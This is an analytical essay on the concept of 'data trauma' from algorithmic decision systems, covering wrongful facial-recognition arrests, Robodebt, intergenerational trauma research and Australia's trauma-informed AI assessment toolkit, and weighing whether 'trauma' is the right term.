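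Even in this case, the software was one of several causes. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search, and that the complaint alleges the Fargo detective sought a warrant without a proper investigation. Lipps also spent part of her detention in Tennessee while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences, and she then could not pay a $100,000 bond. Fargo's police chief at the time admitted that officers had made errors, and a careful officer could have received the same match without seeking her arrest.

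The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, describes Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on facial recognition. She too spent six months in jail, and the ACLU says Maryland police hid their use of the technology from the court that issued the warrant. We can't work out how often this happens from fourteen known cases, especially if police conceal how they found a suspect.

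### Separating the algorithm from the institution

None of this evidence separates the effect of an algorithm from that of the institution using it, and better research designs do not necessarily solve the problem. *Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being*, a 2026 study of survey responses from 245,658 people, treated the gradual introduction of a new British benefits system as a natural experiment. It compared low-income households in areas that already had Universal Credit with those in areas still waiting for it. The reform raised claimants' anxiety by an estimated 0.79 points and lowered their life satisfaction by an estimated 0.66, both on scales of 0 to 10.

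This is stronger evidence of cause than testimony or a single survey, because local authorities got the new system at different times. But it shows a rise in anxiety, which is not the same as trauma. Universal Credit also replaced six benefits and changed far more than the software, so the anxiety could have come from the payment rules, the pressure to find work, the automated calculations or a combination of them.

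To isolate an algorithm's effect, researchers would need to vary the algorithm and keep the rest of the service constant. Courts have already taken part in such an experiment, in which some judges saw risk scores and others did not. Researchers could repeat it and follow the defendants' mental health as well as the judges' decisions. They could also study whether people find a refusal more distressing when a machine makes it, and whether they find it more distressing when nobody can explain it.

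The distinction may matter little for compensation, because Lipps lost her home and car whether the software or the detective was more at fault. But it matters a great deal for prevention, because replacing the software will not help if the officers who act on its results remain careless.

### What passes between generations

Psychologists and biologists have studied how trauma passes through families, which is one of two things Cummings's "intergenerational transmission" could mean. Keaney, Byrne and colleagues describe two main routes in *Intergenerational Trauma*. Severe stress during pregnancy can affect the developing fetus, and parents who have suffered trauma may find it harder to give their children consistent care, particularly if they are also poor or face discrimination.

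Researchers often trace the idea of intergenerational trauma to studies of Holocaust survivors' children, some of whom had psychological problems like those of people who had experienced trauma directly. Later findings were more mixed. In 2003, Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues pooled 32 samples of survivors' families and found the effect only in studies of people who were already patients or under other stress, not in well-designed studies of the general population. A parent's trauma therefore does not reliably produce trauma in a child.

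The most disputed route is epigenetic. Epigenetic changes alter how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Keaney and colleagues report that such changes can pass through several generations in worms, flies and rodents, but that scientists still argue over whether this happens in humans. In a well-known human example, people whose mothers were pregnant during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 later had higher rates of diabetes and heart disease. They were exposed to the famine in the womb, so their illnesses do not show that an effect can pass to descendants who had no contact with the original event. Hunger also affects the body in ways that fear alone does not. Human research on trauma offers more support for family and social routes than for epigenetic ones.

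Records can affect people without any of these mechanisms. Suppose a family from another country moves into a district that police have patrolled too heavily for decades. Their teenage son may receive a high risk score because of his address, although nobody in the family has ever met the local police. If a family that has long been mistreated moves out, their son's score may fall, but any effect of his parents' experiences on how they care for him will remain. Deleting the old files would help the first boy but would not resolve any difficulties the second boy has at home.

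The two processes can still interact. If a mother is jailed because of a score, her absence may affect her children for years, so harm that began with a database may continue through the family. A refusal may also hurt a man more if it reminds him of how a bank treated his parents.

### Whether "trauma" is the right word

Several wider debates bear on Cummings's use of the word "trauma", although their arguments were not directed at her. In 2016, the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to describe how psychologists' concepts of harm had spread to new kinds of events and to milder ones. Data trauma extends trauma in both directions, since being refused a loan by a computer is a new kind of event and is much less severe than combat.

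As an example of what can go wrong, Pai and colleagues note that some researchers counted watching news coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as exposure to trauma. By that definition, nearly everyone in the United States had been exposed, and one estimate put "probable PTSD" at 4% of the population, or about 11 million people. Similarly, if every unfair score counted as a case of data trauma, the number of cases would equal the number of unfair scores, and the term could not be used to identify which people needed help.

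Haslam accepted that widening a concept can be justified. PTSD entered the American diagnostic manual only in 1980, and a strict definition can overlook suffering that later turns out to be serious. Cummings could avoid most of the problem by adopting SAMHSA's definition, which covers emotional harm but still requires lasting effects. Under that definition, a loan applicant who is angry for a week and then borrows elsewhere would have suffered an injustice but not trauma.

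Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar of Indigenous studies, raised a different concern in a 2009 open letter, *Suspending Damage*. Researchers often document a community's pain hoping to win redress for it. Tuck argued that the redress may never come, while the community is left with a reputation for being broken. She called for a moratorium on such research and for work that also considers people's hopes and choices. Talk of trauma "trapped" in a community's data could give the community the same reputation.

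Keaney and colleagues describe a related danger in Australia. They cite the Aboriginal scholar Chelsea Watego, who called the high imprisonment rate of Indigenous Australians an issue of institutional racism and objected when people called it one of intergenerational trauma. Attention to trauma can shift responsibility from the institution to the people it has hurt, especially mothers, whose parenting then comes under closer scrutiny. A welfare agency might record a family as "traumatised" and use that label in its next risk model.

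Cummings has a fairly good answer to this. She links data trauma to "institutional betrayal", which puts the blame on institutions. She also ended her Senate statement with "the legacies we fought so hard to build" and the dreams that data might defer, describing communities with achievements and ambitions, much as Tuck recommended. The danger is greater when other people use the term without the rest of her argument. For example, an agency could offer counselling to people its software had harmed and keep using the software.

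Researchers may also have enough words for these harms already. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and groups the harms in them into five types. A refused loan is an allocative harm, because it withholds a resource or opportunity. Demeaning images of a group are a representational harm, and a face scanner that fails on dark skin causes a quality-of-service harm. The other two types are harms to society as a whole and interpersonal harms, which include damage to health and well-being. Shelby and colleagues warn that using different terms for similar harms makes it harder for researchers to understand one another.

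In 2018, the information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann proposed a more forceful alternative, "data violence", for the harm that people do through the design and use of data systems. She drew on the legal scholar Dean Spade's account of how routine administration can endanger lives. Her term draws attention to the people and organisations responsible, and using it doesn't require proof of psychological injury. In an over-patrolled neighbourhood, the injustice is well documented but residents' psychological state is not, so describing the harm as "data violence" or simply "discrimination" requires fewer unproven claims.

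"Trauma" is more useful for describing harm that remains after someone has corrected the decision. The Canberra Times reported that a Robodebt recipient, Mr Taylor, found old payslips that proved he owed nothing. Taylor said he could no longer trust the government and would never seek welfare again, so a false debt he did not have to pay may still keep him from help he is entitled to. An auditor who looked only at the outcome might count his case as resolved. Lipps still has symptoms after prosecutors dropped the charges, and her lawyers say they asked the police to admit wrongdoing and the police have not done so. "Bias" describes a fault in a decision and gives little guidance on what an institution owes people like these afterwards. In her statement, Cummings called for a "duty of repair".

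## Trauma-informed auditing and who has taken up the idea

Cummings's main remedy for data trauma is a new, "trauma-informed" kind of algorithmic audit. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a system's data, behaviour and effects. She recommended trauma-informed audits to the Senate but did not explain how to carry them out. Researchers in Australia have developed a much more detailed method, apparently independently of her.

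### The audit Cummings proposed

In her Senate statement, Cummings asked for audits, stress testing and red-teaming, as well as trauma-informed "vulnerability audits" and impact assessments, which estimate how a system will affect people. She also called for trauma-informed "data curation and redaction", and for a wider range of experts and community partners to help design, buy and use AI. She hoped this work would encourage a "duty of repair".

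She did not define "vulnerability audit". In computer security, the phrase would suggest a search for weak points that an attacker could exploit. Given her concern with vulnerable groups, she more likely meant a search for the people whom a system could hurt most. Finding out whom a benefits system frightens, for example, requires talking to claimants, which an engineer looking for security flaws does not need to do.

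In red-teaming, testers could give a risk assessment tool two invented defendants who differ only in one arrest from twenty years ago, and measure how much the score changes. They could also pose as vulnerable users of a chatbot. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025), in *AI is being used in social services*, describe how the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after advocates found it giving harmful weight-loss advice. Testers who knew about eating disorders would probably have found this fault before launch.

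Redaction is harder to reconcile with the rest of her argument. If the problem is that data sets retain the past, deleting old records would help. But a bank that deleted its racist loan refusals from 1975 would also destroy the evidence of whom it had wronged, which it would need for any repair. It might be better to archive such files and exclude them from training data. Removing race from every file creates a similar problem, because auditors could no longer compare a tool's results for Black and white applicants.

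The duty of repair is Cummings's most distinctive suggestion, because an audit normally ends with a report. Repair could mean correcting a record, reversing a decision, paying compensation, apologising or providing treatment, and she did not choose among these or say who owes the duty. In the case of Angela Lipps, it could fall on the software company or on either of the two North Dakota police departments.

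The statement also contains no test or measure of trauma, no threshold at which an organisation should withdraw a system, and no body with the power to order a withdrawal, though its three pages leave little room for such details. Cummings was slightly more specific in her October 2023 slides. Under "Due Diligence" she listed human oversight, security, accuracy, traceability, documentation and clear information for users, all of which an auditor could check without considering trauma.

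### The Australian toolkit

The most developed method is the Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit (TIAKIT), which Paul Henman of the University of Queensland and his colleagues designed for social services such as child protection, welfare and domestic violence support. *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2024), a 149-page report, presents the first version. The report contrasts the toolkit with the risk assessments and audits that dominate practical work on AI ethics, and describes the toolkit's approach as a "reflective, constructive exercise".

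The team first planned something closer to Cummings's audit. The ADM+S Centre, the Australian research centre that published the report, says in its project summary, *Trauma-informed AI*, that the aim was an "audit framework" to assess how far an AI's decisions might cause new trauma or retraumatise people. The finished toolkit contains questions for an organisation's staff to answer and does not measure trauma in the people they serve.

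The University of Queensland's *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, a leaflet for prospective users, gives five principles:

- **Empowerment and choice:** users have real control over decisions.
- **Collaboration:** users help to design, deliver and evaluate the service.
- **Trust and transparency:** the organisation explains clearly how and why the system operates.
- **Safety:** the service protects people's physical, emotional and psychological wellbeing.
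- **Intersectionality:** staff consider how a person's several identities affect trauma and recovery.

These headings cover 100 prompt questions. Nickels (2024), in *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems*, quotes two of them, on whether users know that the service relies on an algorithm and whether they can choose to deal with a human. Maitra and colleagues, in their 2025 article, add two more, on whether users helped to design the system and whether they can opt out of it.

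Sleep's *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators* describes a short form with 10 questions and separate sections for particular types of service and technology, so an organisation does not have to answer all 100 questions at once. Henman, Fay and colleagues (2025) say in *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* that organisations can use the toolkit at any stage, from the first idea to evaluation after deployment. The process ends in a service improvement plan, which might, for instance, add a staffed telephone line if clients of a housing service could not reach a human.

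There is still little evidence that the toolkit works. The researchers first piloted it on case studies, including Robodebt, Tessa and a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These cases were already notorious or disputed, so the researchers knew what to look for. The pilot could show that the questions fit known problems, but not that officials who answered them honestly would have stopped Robodebt. In February 2025 the team was about to pilot an online version inside organisations, and a year later it was still looking for participants.

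The team has also turned the toolkit into a game. *Paper, pixels, and play*, a paper presented in June 2026, compares the paper, digital and game versions and reports how each affects participation and discussion about AI. Finding out whether clients suffer less when a service uses the toolkit would require a separate study that follows the clients.

A little evidence on outcomes comes from elsewhere. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) includes a case study of a simple algorithm that supported caseworkers' decisions within a trauma-informed framework. Outcomes improved, but the agency had to invest heavily, so the investment may have contributed as much as the algorithm. The same paper found that caseworkers who were already short of time and resources had to do extra "repair work" when other algorithms disrupted their decisions. An unfunded duty of repair could easily fall on these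 caseworkers too.

### A hypothetical child-welfare tool

Allegheny County's tool illustrates what an auditor would face. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool uses administrative records to estimate the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Since 2016, staff who screen reports of possible child maltreatment have considered this estimate alongside other information when deciding whether to investigate. The tool learns from court orders, so removal is a proxy for danger to the child, much as arrests are a proxy for crime.

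Suppose another county has a similar tool, and someone reports a mother called Ana. She spent part of her childhood in foster care, police arrested her once when she was nineteen, and she had treatment for depression at a public clinic. The county has records of all three, and they give her a high score. Her neighbour had the same illness but saw a private therapist, so the county knows nothing about it and the neighbour's score is low. The four published questions might produce these answers:

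| Question | What the county might find | Effect on Ana's old records |
|---|---|---|
| Do users know about the system? | Most parents have never heard of the score | None, though Ana could start to challenge them |
| Can users deal with a human? | A caseworker takes every call but sees the score | None, unless the caseworker discounts them |
| Can users opt out? | No, because an abusive parent could then avoid scrutiny | None; even an opt-out would leave the files in place |
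| Did users help to design it? | Only staff and developers did | Parents might have objected to counting foster care or clinic visits |

These questions deal well with how Ana experiences the decision. Secrecy and powerlessness can make a bad event more traumatic, so a county that explained the score and offered her a person to talk to might spare her some distress, but her score would stay the same. Only the question about design is likely to bring up the old records, and only if the parents taking part know which records the tool uses. Others among the 100 questions may address the data more directly.

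The opt-out question is also a poor fit for this service. Someone seeking advice can refuse a chatbot and call a helpline instead, but a parent under suspicion cannot expect the county to drop its inquiries. The county could let Ana ask for a review without the score, which would give her some choice without leaving a child unprotected.

A data audit of the real Allegheny tool by HRDAG and the ACLU came much closer to Cummings's concern. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* quotes the audit's finding that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and "offer no means of recourse". The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, says the audit also found overcollection of data, risk by association and no way to amend past data. In Ana's case, an auditor would not need proof that the score has traumatised her to recommend that the county stop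 counting her time in foster care, ignore arrests after a fixed period, and give her a way to correct mistakes.

The Australian researchers recognise that data can perpetuate inequality. Maitra and colleagues mention a US child-welfare tool that unfairly targeted poor, Black and biracial families and families with disabilities, and they say that trauma can pass down through generations, citing the effects of colonisation on First Nations people in Australia. But in her slides, Sleep described their toolkit's five principles as based on "needs and strengths", in contrast to "deficit based" ideas such as bias, fairness and accuracy. The two groups overlap, since she put transparency in one and explainability in the other. Ana's problem mainly concerns bias and accuracy, so her county would need a conventional audit as well as the toolkit.

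### When "trauma-informed" is only a label

By 2022, computer scientists were adapting SAMHSA's guidance for public services to technology, an approach called trauma-informed computing. Zheng, Walquist and colleagues, in *It's Not What We Were Trying to Get At*, describe how this work applied SAMHSA's six principles to user research, security and privacy, AI, and the culture of technology companies. The principles mostly match those of the Australian toolkit, but they also include peer support from people who have experienced trauma. SAMHSA's sixth principle refers to "historical" issues and requires an accurate understanding of historical trauma. This would give an auditor a clearer reason to ask about old records than the toolkit's heading of "intersectionality".

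A practical objection to all these projects, and most of all to Cummings's proposal, is that a company can call its software "trauma-informed" without following any particular procedure. Zheng and colleagues noted that researchers were already describing products this way, although little was known about how design teams applied the principles or decided that a product met them.

Zheng and colleagues studied their own work on Ube, a platform where users of dating apps can donate data about their sexual experiences to train AI to detect the risk of sexual violence. Their team, which included experts on trauma and sexual violence, built the platform over 12 months. Describing an assault could itself retraumatise the donor. Zheng and colleagues reviewed the design documents and identified three elements that another team could record: goals that adapt the trauma-informed approach to the product,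 activities that correspond to particular principles, and design choices that result from those activities. Outsiders can use such a record to question whether a product is trauma-informed, but it does not show that donors were unharmed.

The toolkit offers a similar answer by having organisations document their responses and write an improvement plan. An outsider who obtained both could check whether the promised changes had happened. But the organisation is still assessing itself, and the researchers mention no pass mark or inspector in their descriptions of the toolkit. Stricter rules would create another problem. SAMHSA warns against treating its principles as a rigid checklist, because an organisation can meet every item and still treat people badly. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the documents and interviewing some clients.

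Interviewing clients is difficult. Cummings wants more people from affected communities involved, but Zheng and colleagues cite advice that designers should sometimes avoid working directly with traumatised users and instead consult people who know them well. The Australian team designed its toolkit with social service professionals, although the toolkit includes a question about whether users helped to design the system. Consulting professionals can spare clients from reliving painful events, but a caseworker may miss what Ana would notice. Letting clients choose whether and how to take part would fit the principles better than excluding them all.

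### Who has used Cummings's ideas

The Australian toolkit and trauma-informed computing seem to have developed independently of Cummings's ideas. Nickels reports that the toolkit's funding came from a 2022–23 round for research on auditing AI, which predates the Senate statement, and the team's public accounts of the project do not mention Cummings. Zheng and colleagues do not name her in their review of earlier trauma-informed technology either. Both groups drew on an approach that social work and public health had developed long before.

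Cummings's influence is clearest at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington where she is a nonresident senior fellow. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs its Center for Technology Innovation, founded the AI Equity Lab there in December 2023, with Cummings as co-chair. In a talk a year later, transcribed in Brookings' *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical* (2024), Turner Lee said the two had set it up after discussing "the trauma that's baked in the data of AI systems". This wording is very close to Cummings's, though it isn't her exact term, "data trauma". By then the lab had brought together more than 100 experts in journalism, education, health care and criminal justice, and was about to publish papers on several of these fields.

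Turner Lee also described individual cases, which Cummings's statement lacked. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in front of her children when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software matched her to a 2015 photograph. Crystal Marie McDaniels, who was self-employed, needed 16 attempts to get a mortgage, by Turner Lee's account, because an algorithm did not recognise her work as steady. Woodruff's arrest could well have been traumatic, but neither case shows data about past injustice causing new harm. The old photograph was not a record of past discrimination, and the fault in the mortgage case, as Turner Lee described it, was a poor measure of employment.

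Other organisations have mostly reported Cummings's ideas rather than developed them. In her account of the Data for Black Lives conference, Akanegbu wrote that Cummings uses a trauma-informed approach "to center Black experiences" in discussions of technology, but did not use the term "data trauma". She also reported that another speaker, Jasmine McNealy, proposed data trusts, through which communities would control how others collect and use their data. A trust could put Cummings's idea of curation into practice by giving the people described in the records a say in which ones a developer could use.

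The University of Virginia lists data trauma among Cummings's research subjects, although this only describes her own work. Brookings lists algorithmic justice and data justice among her areas of expertise, but not data trauma. No regulator or professional auditing body is known to have adopted her proposal.

Other people use the phrase "data trauma" for different things, so counting its appearances would exaggerate Cummings's influence. *Data Trauma*, a paper from the State University of New York at Buffalo, analyses "iatrogenic data trauma", meaning harm from the way health services collect, store and use sensitive patient data. A hospital could cause this harm without any algorithm, by keeping a stigmatising note in a patient's file. Open Secret's *Data Trauma*, a glossary entry from KW, a contemporary art institution in Berlin, is closer to Cummings because it describes the psychological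 and physical effects of algorithmic systems. But it attributes this harm to companies that treat users as commodities, which could harm someone whose community had no history of discrimination.
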